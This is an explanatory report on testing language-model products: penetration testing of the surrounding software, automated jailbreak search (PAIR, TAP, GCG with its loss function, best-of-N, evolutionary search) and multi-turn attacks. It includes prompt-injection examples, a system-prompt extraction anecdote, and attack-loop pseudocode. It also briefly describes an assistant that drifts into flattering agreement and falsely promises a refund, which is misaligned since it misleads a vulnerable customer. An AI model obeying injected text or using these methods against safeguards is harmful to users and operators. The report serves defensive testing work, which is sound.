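# Penetration testing, algorithmic red teaming and long-conversation testing of language-model products

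## What is tested, and the three ways of testing it

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies usually sell the model as part of ordinary software, with a web page to type into, a login, a database to search and filters. The whole deployed service, such as a chatbot or customer-support assistant, is called a language-model product. Its software can have flaws, as any web application can, that let a stranger read other people's records. Someone can also word a message cleverly enough to make the model write what its rules forbid. The product's behavior can also worsen gradually over a long conversation, so that it behaves well for ten exchanges but badly by the fortieth.

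Penetration testing is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into a defined system through faults in its software, configuration or access rules. Algorithmic red teaming uses a program to generate many hostile prompts and score the replies. Long-conversation testing follows one conversation, or several linked sessions, over many turns. A turn is one user message and the reply to it. The methods overlap somewhat, but one is a poor substitute for another.

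### The layers of a product

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes most AI systems as models embedded in layers of conventional software, and an attacker can exploit a weakness in any layer. The running example in this report is a support assistant on the website of a fictional retail bank. The assistant searches the bank's help pages and the customer's record, looks up transactions, opens disputes over payments, sends email and remembers past sessions.

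Suppose a customer writes that she does not recognise an £84 payment from Tuesday. Two layers are involved before the model does anything. The hosting is the servers, cloud accounts and stored keys on which everything runs. The web interface is where she logged in and where the account software attached her identity to the request. A guardrail, which is a filter or check outside the model, screens her message. The software then assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives when it composes a reply. It starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. An example from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), begins "You are a helpful financial assistant"; the invented bank's version goes on to forbid investment advice and any talk of other customers' accounts. The software next adds the notes that the memory layer saved from earlier sessions, then the conversation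 so far and the new message. Retrieval, a search step, adds the help page on disputed payments and the relevant lines of the customer's record.

The model runs only at this point. It cannot look up a transaction itself, so it writes a request in a set format, and a piece of ordinary code called a tool carries out the request and returns the result as text. The model then writes a request to open a dispute, another to send a confirming email, and finally a reply, which a second guardrail screens before it reaches the user. NIST uses the term "agent" for a system that repeatedly acts on the model's output and feeds the results back to the model.

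Much of this is ordinary software and fails in familiar ways. The system prompt is different because it is text placed before the rest of the model's input, and no code enforces it. The model usually follows it because training has made that likely. NIST traces many of the security faults in such applications to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through one channel, and compares this to the flaw behind SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field. Prompt injection is the equivalent for language models, in which a model wrongly obeys a piece of text as an instruction. It is direct when the user types the text, and indirect when the text arrives in a document, a web page or a tool's output. For example, a dishonest merchant could write a command into the description of a card payment, and the bank assistant would receive it when a customer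 asked about the charge.

Because a product has several layers, its safety also can't be judged from a score for the model inside it. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) attacked fifteen commercial models for the network-equipment company Cisco. They warn that their figures describe only the models, without the system prompts, filters and custom software of a deployed product. The bank might add a guardrail that stops half of those attacks, or a tool that lets an otherwise harmless attack result in a payment dispute. The *AI Testing Guide* from OWASP, a software security foundation, therefore has separate chapters on applications, models, infrastructure and data.

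### What each tester controls and looks for

In a penetration test, the tester controls whatever a real intruder could, such as network requests, login attempts and uploaded files. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) describes the work as mimicking real attacks to find ways round a system's security features. Whether the system has failed is a matter of fact. For example, it has failed if the tester logs in to the invented bank as one customer, changes the account number in a web request and receives another customer's statement. The guide describes a working exploit as verifying a fault that was previously only suspected. The tester then keeps the access and knowledge gained, may install tools on the machine, and begins the next step from there. Most such tests look for combinations of faults that together give more access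 than any one of them would.

In algorithmic red teaming, the tester usually works only with text. A program writes a hostile prompt, sends it to the model or product and passes the reply on for scoring, repeating this thousands of times if the budget allows. The main aim is to find jailbreaks, which are inputs or series of inputs that get a model to produce what its rules forbid. A judge, either human or automated, decides whether a reply qualifies. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) compares four kinds of judge. A keyword list is easy to control but ignores meaning. A trained classifier is more robust but performs poorly on kinds of harm absent from its training examples. A second language model is quick to set up but can judge specialist matters such as finance badly. People judge best, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree about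 what counts as a successful attack.

The usual result is an attack success rate (ASR), which is the number of attempts the judge scores as successful divided by the total number of attempts. If 14 of 200 prompts get the bank assistant to recommend a share, the ASR is 7 per cent for those prompts and that judge, with one try per prompt. A different judge, or ten tries per prompt, would give a different rate. Purpura and colleagues add that the conventional ASR ignores whether the reply was relevant or useful, so an attempt can count as successful even if the model agrees to help and then gives a useless answer. The attacking program may keep the prompt and score from each attempt, but the target normally keeps nothing because the next attempt starts a new conversation.

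In long-horizon conversational testing, the tester plays one side of a whole conversation. The tester may be a person acting as the customer or a simulated user, which is a language model instructed to act as, for example, a retired teacher worried about a payment to her landlord. The customer can be hostile or ordinary. Sometimes the failure is a single forbidden reply at turn thirty, which a judge can score much as before. The failure can also be drift, a gradual change in the model's behaviour as the conversation grows. No single reply is plainly wrong in that case, so the judge has to read the transcript from the start. The conversation carries over from each turn to the next, and in a product with memory, some of it also carries over into the next session.

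### Fifty attempts are not fifty turns

An automated attack can make many attempts without holding a long conversation. PAIR, a well-known automated attacker, repeats a loop in which one language model writes a prompt, the target replies, an evaluator scores the exchange, and the attacking model uses the score to rewrite the prompt. After fifty rounds against the bank assistant, the prompt may be very refined, but the assistant has received each version as the opening message of a new conversation. Only the attacker uses the results of earlier rounds. Purpura and colleagues make the same observation about the whole family of such attacks, which keep track of earlier versions of a prompt but draw on no real history with the target.

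Suppose one customer talks to the assistant for fifty turns. On each turn, the software gives the model as much of the transcript so far as fits, and the model continues it. By turn fifty, that transcript can include forty-nine of the model's own replies. If the model conceded at turn twelve that a payment "does look fraudulent", that concession is part of the text it is continuing, and a retraction would be inconsistent with everything since. Purpura and colleagues retell an attack that exploits this. The attacker asks for an essay on the terrible health effects of the herbicide Agent Orange, and then for an essay arguing the opposite. The aim is to get the model to claim that the effects were overstated, and the second request presumably looks like a debating exercise because it follows the first essay.

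Purpura and colleagues classify both procedures as "multi-turn" attacks. That label describes the attacker's work fairly, but it hides the difference that matters most when choosing a test, which is whether the target sees the earlier rounds. In this report, a turn is always one that the target can see, so PAIR's fifty rounds are fifty conversations of one turn each. However, if all fifty attempts come from a single test account and the bank assistant saves notes after every session, even the second attempt is not entirely fresh unless someone wipes the notes.

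### Chance, and harm without an intruder

The bank assistant may give different replies to the same message. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. A different draw near the start can turn "I can't" into "I can", and the rest of the reply then follows from that wording. Developers can lower a setting called temperature, which concentrates the draws on the most likely tokens, but even at the lowest setting, small differences in the hardware's arithmetic can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. Replies can also differ because retrieval fetched a different help page, the assistant's memory has grown, or the supplier has updated the model.

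Because a language model's responses can vary, a single test is less reliable for a model than for conventional software. The tester who obtained a stranger's statement by editing an account number can expect to obtain it again tomorrow, unless someone has repaired the fault or changed the system. But if a model refuses a request 97 times in 100, a tester who sends it once will probably see a refusal and record a pass. Sinha and colleagues therefore advise security teams to design tests that capture this variation, for instance by randomising them. How many tries are needed for a reliable attack success rate (ASR) is a statistical question.

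A more basic difference from ordinary security work is that a safety failure may involve no intruder. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) distinguishes AI safety, which concerns harm from misuse or malfunction, from AI security, which is defence against malicious actors. For example, a customer of the invented bank who is frightened about her debts might write to the assistant for an hour. It agrees with her a little more each time and finally assures her, falsely, that the bank will refund the money. She attacked nothing, and every login check worked. This failure would not appear in an ASR, because there was no attack to count in the denominator. Purpura and colleagues concede in a footnote that their metrics leave out such false statements, although these can do harm without malice.

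The event also wouldn't fit easily into a security team's usual brief. Sinha and colleagues describe traditional cyber exercises as mainly about financial or reputational harm to organisations, whereas conversational systems have raised worries about users' mental health. They recommend bringing in psychologists or sociologists when a test covers such harms. That seems right to me only for judging the conversation, because someone still has to produce the hour of it.

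### Where the methods came from, and what "red teaming" means

Penetration testing is by far the oldest of these methods. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace organised attacks on one's own computer systems to the US National Security Agency, which had teams probe classified systems in the 1980s, and to the "tiger teams" that other organisations hired for similar work. In 2008 Scarfone and colleagues set out the procedure in phases for federal agencies. Algorithmic red teaming came out of machine-learning research. Early programs replaced words in existing prompts with synonyms. According to Purpura and colleagues, researchers began having language models write the attacks in about 2022, partly because human testers were expensive and crowd workers tended to fall back on templates. Long-conversation testing has a shorter and more scattered history.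 Testing for attacks by hostile users owes much to human testers who found multi-turn attacks that automated methods missed. Interest in testing conversations with ordinary users came from worries about psychological harm.

The meaning of "red teaming" has changed as the term moved from war games to security and then to AI. Majumdar and colleagues trace the colour to a Prussian war game of 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. In American Cold War simulations, red stood for the Soviet Union. Security professionals still use the term for people who play the enemy. NIST's glossary entry *red team*, which reproduces a 2022 definition for national-security systems, describes an authorised group of people who emulate an adversary's attack on an enterprise. NIST's definition for AI, from 2025, describes a structured testing effort to find flaws in an AI system, "often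 adopting adversarial methods". Under this definition, testers need not emulate an adversary, and the flaws they look for include undesirable behaviour that no one provoked.

Practice has also narrowed in another way. When thousands of people signed up to red-team eight language models at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, their tasks included getting a model to give a wrong answer in mathematics or reveal a fake credit card number. They did this by typing prompts, and CSET reports that some experts think such work resembles stress-testing software more than what a cyber red team does. Majumdar and colleagues complain that red teaming was once meant to question a whole plan but is now used to look for flaws in models. Practitioners also disagree about what red teaming is. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, staff at outside testing firms described it as simulated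 attack aimed at technical risks, while a risk manager likened it to content moderation done in advance.

Published research on cyber red teams and AI red teams barely overlaps. Sinha and colleagues report, from a review of 69 papers about cyber red teams and 99 about AI red teams, that none of the cyber papers recorded an attack on an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none of them mentioned scanning a system or analysing it for software vulnerabilities. A buyer who asks two suppliers for "red teaming" may therefore receive two services with almost nothing in common. Sinha and colleagues would merge the teams, but others disagree. From here on, "algorithmic red teaming" means only the automated generation and scoring of hostile prompts, penetration tests are always called penetration tests, and "red teaming" without an adjective appears only where a source uses it.

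## Penetration testing of the software around the model

Penetration testers work mainly on the parts of the bank assistant outside its model, such as the login page, databases, search service and the code connecting them. NIST Special Publication 800-115, by Scarfone and colleagues, divides a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. OWASP's Web Security Testing Guide (current stable version 4.2) is closer to a checklist of things to try on a web application. Its chapter *Web Application Security Testing* has twelve groups of tests, including authentication, authorisation, session management, input validation and error handling. A tester can follow the NIST phases and take the individual tests from OWASP.

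### Scope and rules of engagement

During planning, the testers and the client agree in writing on rules of engagement, which set out what the testers may attack, how and at what hours, and how they must handle the data they collect. The agreement also gives the testers permission, which they need because most organisations' policies prohibit attacks on their own systems. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that lawyers always help plan a test this intrusive, and that testers check that every public address on their list belongs to the client. For the invented bank, the list would cover the web interface, the search service, the tools and the cloud accounts. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the bank cannot give permission to attack them.

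The two sides also agree on what the tester starts with. An external test begins with little more than a list of network addresses, while an internal test begins behind the firewall with some access. For the bank assistant, two ordinary customer accounts would be a good starting point, because a stranger who opens an account is a realistic attacker and much of the software can be reached only after login.

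A test on the live system can knock it offline or expose real customers' data. A copy filled with invented data is safer, but Scarfone and colleagues warn that copies usually differ from the original in ways that hide faults. In the bank's case, a copy with an empty search index could not show one customer's letters to another, even if the access rules were broken.

### From reconnaissance to exploitation

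Discovery starts with reconnaissance, in which the tester collects public information such as domain names, staff names and technical documentation. The next step is enumeration, in which she lists each machine, each port (a numbered channel on which a machine accepts connections), and the program and version that answers there. For a web application, she also lists the endpoints, the addresses the page calls in the background. The bank assistant shows the user one text box, but the browser may call one endpoint to start a session, another to load old conversations and a third to upload a receipt. A program that records the browser's traffic will reveal these endpoints.

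Vulnerability analysis compares this inventory with databases of known faults. Automated scanners do this quickly, but they raise many false alarms and can miss new or obscure faults that a person would find. A scan shows only that a fault may exist, so the tester tries to exploit it in the attack phase.

An exploit often gives only partial access, so the tester goes back to discovery and looks at what she can now reach, to check how far an intruder could get. For example, a stolen password for a test server may give access to a file that contains the key to the customer database. She and the client can agree in advance that she will stop before any action that would cause damage. Scarfone and colleagues also want every command logged with its time and the machine it came from, so that the client can tell the tester's actions from those of a real intruder who attacks during the test.

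### What to check in the bank assistant

After a customer logs in, the server gives her browser a session token, a long random string that identifies her in later requests. The tester checks whether the token still works after logout, whether the server limits password guesses, and whether every endpoint checks the token. The tester separately checks whether the server confirms that a conversation belongs to the customer requesting it. If conversations are numbered and the server returns any conversation whose number the browser sends, any logged-in customer can read another's chats.

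The assistant's tools have their own credentials. For example, the code that opens disputes logs in to the payment system with a key. The tester searches for that key in the page's source, error messages and logs, and checks what it permits. A tool that only looks up transactions should not have a key that can move money. Tools should also take the customer's identity from the login session, because an attacker could use prompt injection to manipulate an identity that the model writes into its request.

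Suppose customers can paste a link to an online receipt, which the bank's server then fetches. The tester pastes a link to an address that only machines inside the bank can reach. If the server fetches it, the bank has a server-side request forgery fault, in which an outsider uses a trusted server to make requests he could not make himself. In the example in University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Server Side Request Forgery*, the link points to an internal store of security credentials. In Y-Security's *Testing for Server-Side Request Forgery* (2023), a copy of the OWASP test for this fault, the tester finds where the server accepts such input, checks whether an exploit works, and assesses the severity. In the worst cases, the attacker can run his own code on the server.

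The model's replies are also input to the web page that displays them. If the page treats a reply as web code, a script inside it will run in the reader's browser with the reader's login. That reader could be a staff member who later opens the conversation to review a complaint. To test for this, it is better to bypass the model and send the page a fixed reply containing a harmless script, which gives the same result every time. An assistant asked to repeat the script might refuse on one try and comply on the next. The fix belongs in the page's code, which should display such text without running it.

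### One fault from discovery to retest

The bank keeps notes from earlier sessions and scanned letters in one search index for all customers. Each entry carries a customer number, and a search should return only the logged-in customer's entries. OWASP's *Testing for Insecure Direct Object References (OTG-AUTHZ-004)* covers the fault that occurs when this restriction is missing, in which an application opens a record because the user supplied its identifier, without checking that the user may see it. The article, as copied on the documentation site ok-chklist, recommends testing with at least two user accounts, because the tester then knows which records belong to whom and need not guess their names.

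The tester logs in as customer B and tells the assistant that her landlord is called Quillfeather, a name unlikely to appear anywhere else. The software saves a note. She then logs in as customer A and searches for the name, which returns nothing, as it should. In the recorded traffic, she notices that the browser sends A's customer number with each search. She replaces it with B's number and sends the request again, and the server returns the note about Quillfeather.

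The tester next checks how far the fault extends. The same request fails without a login, so an attacker needs an account. Requests to change B's note also fail, but she can retrieve scanned letters that she uploaded to B's account. Customer numbers run in sequence, so an attacker could work through all of them. She does not try this, because the two accounts have already demonstrated the fault without exposing a real customer.

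The tester can observe the fault itself by sending the request directly to the search service. Asking the assistant about B's landlord would have been a much worse test. The model might decline to answer even with the note in its context, and the tester would then record a pass for a system that had already leaked the data. The model might also invent a landlord.

She then has to say how serious it is. The usual scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and which, as Scarfone and colleagues note, the US National Vulnerability Database uses for its entries. In version 3.1, the base score for a fault whose effects stay within one component is the sum of two numbers, rounded up to one decimal place:

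- Exploitability is 8.22 multiplied by four weights. The attack works over the internet (0.85), needs no special conditions (0.77), requires an ordinary login (0.62) and needs no action from the victim (0.85). The product is 2.84.
- Impact is 6.42 multiplied by a weight for the damage. A serious loss of confidentiality counts 0.56, and here the attacker can neither alter data nor take the service down, so the product is 3.60.

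The sum is 6.43, so the score is 6.5, which is "medium" (4.0 to 6.9). If the request had worked without a login, the third weight would have been 0.85 and the score 7.5, which is "high". The "critical" band starts at 9.0.

A CVSS rating of "Medium" seems low for a fault that lets any customer read every other customer's letters. The base score describes the technical fault, and it would be the same if the index held trivial documents that the bank had classed as confidential. It also doesn't reflect how many people the fault affects. A tester should therefore report the score together with a judgement of what the fault means for this particular bank, and the bank should not decide the order of repairs by CVSS score alone.

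The report gives the exact request, the reply, the severity and a recommended repair. Scarfone and colleagues also want it to include the root cause, because a single fault often comes from a weakness in how the organisation works. Here the search service accepts a number sent by the browser without checking it. The team that owns the service should take the number from the login session instead, and apply the filter before any text reaches the model. Adding a line to the system prompt forbidding the model to discuss other customers would not fix the fault, since anyone could still send the altered request and read the reply.

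The bank tries the repair on a test system before installing it. The tester then retests it by repeating the original steps exactly, which Scarfone and colleagues consider necessary for verifying a repair. The server now refuses the altered request. The tester also checks that A can still find her own notes and that no older, faulty version of the endpoint is still online. The bank keeps the altered request as a regression test, a stored test rerun after each change to check whether a known fault has returned.

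### Ordinary faults in real AI products

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a server-side request forgery that Microsoft's AI red team found in a video-processing application. The application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for converting video. The testers scanned the application's services, uploaded a specially written m3u8 file, a playlist that can specify where a video program fetches its content, and checked the replies for details of internal resources. The attack did not depend on the model's output. An attacker could have used the fault to reach those resources and gain higher privileges. The service's owners updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access. The isolation is arguably the more valuable repair, because it also limits the damage from undiscovered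 FFmpeg faults.

The same paper also cites a less familiar fault that other researchers had found in GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. Encryption hid the content of the replies but not the length of each token, so an eavesdropper could use the lengths alone to reconstruct replies and infer what users had discussed. Bullwinkel and colleagues stress that only a more secure way of sending the data could solve this.

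In January 2025 the cloud-security company Wiz examined the public systems of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that had just become famous for its R1 model. Wiz's researchers listed about 30 internet-facing subdomains, most of which looked harmless. They then checked for unusual ports and found two, 8123 and 9000, that led to a database with no password. One table held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it.

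The researchers found the database within minutes, using only reconnaissance and enumeration. They stopped after listing its contents, so they did not test their warning that an attacker might also have taken passwords and files from the server. Fortune (2025) based its report of the exposure on Wiz's account. Wiz sells cloud security and has a commercial interest in its conclusion that the immediate dangers of AI come from infrastructure, but the open database is good evidence for that conclusion in this case.

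*Would you like an IDOR with that?*, published on ian.sh, describes how the researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry reached applicants' records through the software around a hiring chatbot after failing to manipulate the chatbot itself. Paradox.ai built the chatbot, Olivia, for McHire, the site most participating McDonald's franchisees use to screen applicants. In June 2025 Carroll and Curry applied for a job there and tried prompt injection on Olivia, which failed because the bot seemed limited to prepared replies. They then found a login link for Paradox.ai staff and entered "123456" as both username and password, which made them administrators of a test restaurant. The restaurant's page fetched each applicant's record by number. Their own test application was number 64,185,742 or close to it, and when they lowered the number, they received a stranger's name and contact details, along with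 a token for logging in as that applicant.

The widely reported figure of 64 million applicants appears to come from that record number. Carroll and Curry opened only a few records, and one person can apply for several jobs, so "64 million records" is a safer description. According to Communications of the ACM, Paradox.ai had set up the test account in 2019. The company called the lapse an isolated incident that did not affect its other customers, but Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, questioned this because of recent breaches involving Paradox.ai employees in Vietnam. Sending Olivia a thousand hostile prompts might well have produced a low attack success rate, even though anyone who guessed the password could open the applicants' records.

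The accounts of an exposure at the consulting firm McKinsey are harder to assess. In early 2026 the start-up CodeWall directed an autonomous AI agent at Lilli, McKinsey's internal assistant. According to Outpost24's *How an AI Agent Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, Lilli's public technical documentation listed more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which required no login. One of those 22 was vulnerable to SQL injection. The Decoder explains that Lilli's code kept the values in a request separate from the database command, a standard precaution, but copied the field names directly into the command. The agent put its attack in the field names and learned a little more from each error message. After fifteen rounds it began to receive live data, and within two hours it could read and write to the whole database.

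CodeWall claimed access to 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files. According to ig.technology, McKinsey replied that an investigation with an outside forensics firm had found no evidence of compromised client data, and that the files were stored separately and were never at risk. The two statements about files may be compatible, because The Stack quotes CodeWall as describing storage paths and file metadata, which would let an attacker list documents without opening them. McKinsey's reply about the files does not settle whether CodeWall had access to the chat messages.

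CodeWall sells automated attack testing, so it had a reason to dramatise the story, and its statement that McKinsey's own scanners had found nothing in two years also advertises its product. However, DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey’s AI platform in two hours* (2026) reports that a vulnerability programme had invited the test. The database also held Lilli's 95 system prompts, and an attacker with write access could have changed the assistant's instructions for every employee without installing any new code. Testing the model's resistance to hostile prompts would not have prevented this.

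### How often companies repair what testers find

These cases show that ordinary faults can expose very large amounts of data from AI products. They do not indicate how common such faults are, because researchers rarely publish tests that found nothing.

The available counts have a similar weakness. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, by a penetration-testing manager at the security company, cites 2025 figures from HackerOne, whose platform lets companies pay outsiders to report faults. Valid reports of AI vulnerabilities rose by 210 per cent in a year, and valid reports of prompt injection by 540 per cent. Both companies earn money from testing. More importantly, the figures count reports, which also increase if more people look or more companies offer rewards. They do not show what share of the serious findings were fixed.

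Paradox.ai disabled the password within two hours of the researchers' first message and confirmed a full repair in a little over 28 hours. A company that knows outsiders are about to publish a flaw is under pressure to fix it quickly. That pressure is absent when the same finding is in a confidential report, so these times are not good evidence of how quickly companies usually make repairs. A buyer who wants to know whether penetration tests improve a product should ask for the dates of the retests as well as the number of faults found.

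### What a penetration test can and cannot establish

The great strength of penetration testing is that it proves a fault exists. Anyone with the report can send the altered request to the bank's search service and see the stranger's note arrive. The team that runs the service is clearly responsible for the repair, and a retest shows whether the fault is fixed. Bullwinkel and colleagues contrast traditional faults like this one, which are usually reproducible and explainable, with prompts that produce harmful replies. The tester may not know why such a prompt worked or how often it will work, and the severity is harder to assess because people may disagree about whether the reply was harmful. Some traditional faults are also hard to reproduce, such as race conditions, in which an attack succeeds only if it arrives at exactly the right moment.

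Conventional penetration tests are limited because they need a definite rule about what the software should do, and no such rule exists for most of what a model writes. NVISO describes an unnamed team whose chatbot had to keep its system prompt secret. The team tested it against known jailbreaks, but two days after launch a user extracted the prompt with a slightly different trick. Nothing crashed and no access check failed. The anecdote cannot be verified, but the way the chatbot failed is fairly ordinary. NVISO still recommends conventional tests for logins, input checks, output filters and request limits, which all have definite correct behaviour.

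Penetration testing can also miss rare failures and harm that involves no intruder. If a failure occurs in 3 conversations out of 100, a tester who tries ten times has about a three in four chance of missing it. A false promise of a refund can harm a customer without breaking any access rule.

The result of a penetration test also becomes less reliable over time. Scarfone and colleagues call an assessment a snapshot of security at one moment, and suggest that a yearly penetration test may be sufficient if the organisation runs cheaper scans in between. That advice dates from 2008, whereas the bank might rewrite its system prompt every week and add a new tool every month, and its supplier might replace the model without asking. The regression test for the search index would still work after these changes, but it would not cover a new endpoint that a developer had added since the penetration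 test. Scarfone and colleagues also observe that administrators sometimes tighten their settings before an announced test and loosen them afterwards, in which case the report describes settings that were only temporary.

### When penetration testers add prompt attacks

Many penetration testers would reply that this describes an outdated service. NVISO, which employs such testers, now treats prompt injection and jailbreaks as part of the job, and Bullwinkel and colleagues combine handwritten prompts with conventional exploits. This is an improvement because a tester who knows the bank's tools and access rules can tell a merely embarrassing reply from one that leads to an unauthorised action, which is often impossible from the text of the reply alone.

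But a prompt finding needs different evidence than the altered search request did. The tester has to report how many times they sent the prompt, whether each try started a new conversation, and who judged the replies. Retesting is also harder, because the model may refuse the original prompt by chance, or the developers may have blocked that exact wording and left a close paraphrase working. It may also be unclear who should fix the problem, since the bank controls the system prompt and the guardrails while the supplier controls the model. CVSS is little help in scoring the finding because it has no metric for how often an attack succeeds, such as 4 times in 50.

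Time also limits how many prompts a tester can try. In a two-week engagement that also covers the login, the tools and the search index, a tester might have two days for prompts and write a few hundred. That is enough to find some weaknesses, but a sample that small, chosen by one person, is a poor basis for estimating how often the assistant fails. Adding hostile prompts also doesn't test ordinary customers' conversations, which the scope would have to include separately.

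## Algorithmic red teaming: automated search for prompts that break the rules

A penetration tester writes a few hundred prompts by hand, but a program can send thousands overnight and use each reply to write the next one. Most of these programs share a basic structure and differ mainly in how they choose the next prompt.

### The loop of attacker, target and judge

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe automated attacks as a repeated cycle of four steps: propose prompts, score the results, select the most promising, and update whatever guides the next proposals. With an attacker that proposes, a target that replies and a judge that scores, the cycle looks like this:

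```
inputs: goals, attacker, target, judge, threshold, max_tries

for each goal:
    history = empty
    repeat up to max_tries times:
        prompt = attacker(goal, history)
        reply  = target(prompt)            # a new conversation
        score  = judge(goal, prompt, reply)
        add prompt, reply and score to history
        if score >= threshold:
            record a success and go to the next goal

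ASR = goals with a success / all goals
```

A goal is a sentence such as "get the assistant to recommend a particular share". The attacker can be a list of prompts, a search algorithm or another language model. The search for one goal stops when a reply reaches the threshold or the tries run out. The ASR here counts goals instead of attempts, so a goal achieved on the twenty-fifth try counts the same as one achieved on the first.

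Each attempt requires one call to the attacker, one to the target and one to the judge. If the invented bank tests 200 goals with up to 25 tries each, it makes at most 5,000 attempts, which would cost $100 at an assumed two cents each. The judge can be the most expensive part. In *AutoRISE* (2026), where an AI agent devises and revises attack strategies, two complete runs cost $115.85 in model fees over about 15 hours. Judging accounted for 54 to 72 per cent of that, because three judges read every exchange in full. A bank that attacks its whole product also needs a test copy, since a successful prompt may otherwise open a real dispute or send a real email.

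### Fixed prompt banks and repeated sampling

The simplest attacker is a fixed list. Each entry is either a complete prompt or a template, which is a known jailbreak with a gap where the program inserts the goal. The attacker does not use the history. A fixed list needs few resources, and the bank can use it to compare two versions of its assistant on identical prompts.

However, such lists go out of date quickly. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) rebuilt several published attacks as handwritten templates and tried them on recent models that operate a computer for the user. None of the 40 attempts succeeded, although one of the original attacks had a 98 per cent success rate against the older GPT-4o. The models may have improved, or the templates may have lost what made the originals work, since some of the originals came from programs that had adapted to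 their target. The 40 failures are therefore weak evidence of how a new attack would perform against the same models.

Nasr and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses tools to carry out office tasks and the attack text arrives in a tool's output. The benchmark's standard attack template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini. An adaptive search succeeded in 75 per cent of cases, and the successful searches took a median of 58 queries to first succeed. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the template succeeded in 30 per cent of cases and the search in all of them, with a median of 13 queries. Neither model had any extra defence in these runs.

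Repeated sampling, or best-of-N, relies on the randomness of the replies. The program makes N independent attempts at the same goal, with the same prompt or different ones, and keeps the best result. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) gave one attacking model a fixed number of queries against an OpenAI model and compared independent attempts with attempts revised in light of earlier results. Revision succeeded more often for the same number of queries, and its advantage was largest when many queries were allowed. Repeated sampling is still worth running, mainly as a baseline for more elaborate methods.

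### Gradient search over tokens

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023, looks for a string of tokens that makes the model comply when added to the end of a forbidden request. The program first chooses the opening of a compliant reply, such as "Sure", and computes a loss:

loss = −log P(compliant opening | request + suffix)

The loss falls as the opening becomes more probable. The program uses the gradient of the loss to estimate which replacement tokens would lower it most at each position in the suffix. It then picks a batch of promising single-token replacements, measures the loss for each, keeps the best and repeats the process. The finished suffix often looks like gibberish. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise a suffix of only 20 tokens.

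Computing the gradient also requires the model's weights, so the bank can't run GCG on a supplier's closed model. However, a suffix found on an open model sometimes works on other models.

Results on newer models are mixed. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG on three open models, using a standard set of harmful requests and GPT-4o as the judge. It succeeded on 62.6 per cent of prompts for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 39.9 per cent for one with 1 billion, and 4.0 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B, which has about 20 billion. On requests for harmful code, the rate for GPT-OSS-20B was 12.3 per cent. They conclude that larger models resist the attack better, but the models come from three developers who trained them differently, so size is only one possible explanation. They also used smaller batches and fewer steps than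 the original method, which could matter most on the largest model.

*Claudini* (2026) gives a reason to take gradient search seriously. AI agents started with more than 30 existing attack algorithms and a fixed computing budget, and repeatedly wrote and tested new ones. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model built to classify content, their best attacks succeeded on up to 80 per cent of unseen requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while no existing algorithm exceeded 50 per cent. This matters to the bank if its guardrail is an open model, because an attacker can download the same model and practise on it without sending the bank any messages.

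Nasr and colleagues nevertheless call current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text.

### Refinement and tree search by a second model

In PAIR, a method introduced in 2023, one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt for another to make it break its rules. PAIR needs only the target's replies, so it works on closed models and complete products. However, it can use all its attempts refining an unpromising idea.

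Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), published later in 2023, develops several attack prompts at once. The attacking model writes several variants of each surviving prompt, and an evaluator discards variants that have strayed from the goal before they reach the target. The target answers the rest, the judge scores the replies, and only the best-scoring prompts go into the next round. With four variants of each of ten survivors, a round starts with 40 candidates, of which perhaps 25 reach the target.

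TAP still works on some fairly recent models. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports a 96 per cent success rate for TAP against Meta's Llama Scout, with an average of 25.4 trials per goal. GAP, a related method, needed 8.6. At those rates, the bank's 200 goals would take about 5,100 attempts with TAP and 1,700 with GAP. The paper interprets TAP's higher number as a sign that the model resists tree search. A simpler explanation is that tree search sends several variants per round by design, so it uses more trials even on an easy target.

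A good result against an off-the-shelf version of PAIR or TAP is weak evidence of safety. Nasr and colleagues criticise developers for testing their defences with generic attacks on small budgets. They argue that the attacker should know how the defence works and adapt to it.

### Evolutionary search for varied attacks

A search that keeps only the highest-scoring prompts tends to end up with many copies of one trick. Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method from researchers at Meta and several universities, counters this by storing prompts in a grid. The rows might be kinds of harm and the columns styles of attack, such as role play or technical jargon. Each cell holds the best prompt found so far for that combination. The program picks a stored prompt, has a language model rewrite it to fit another cell, and replaces that cell's prompt only if the judge rates the new one higher. The finished grid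 shows which combinations the search has covered.

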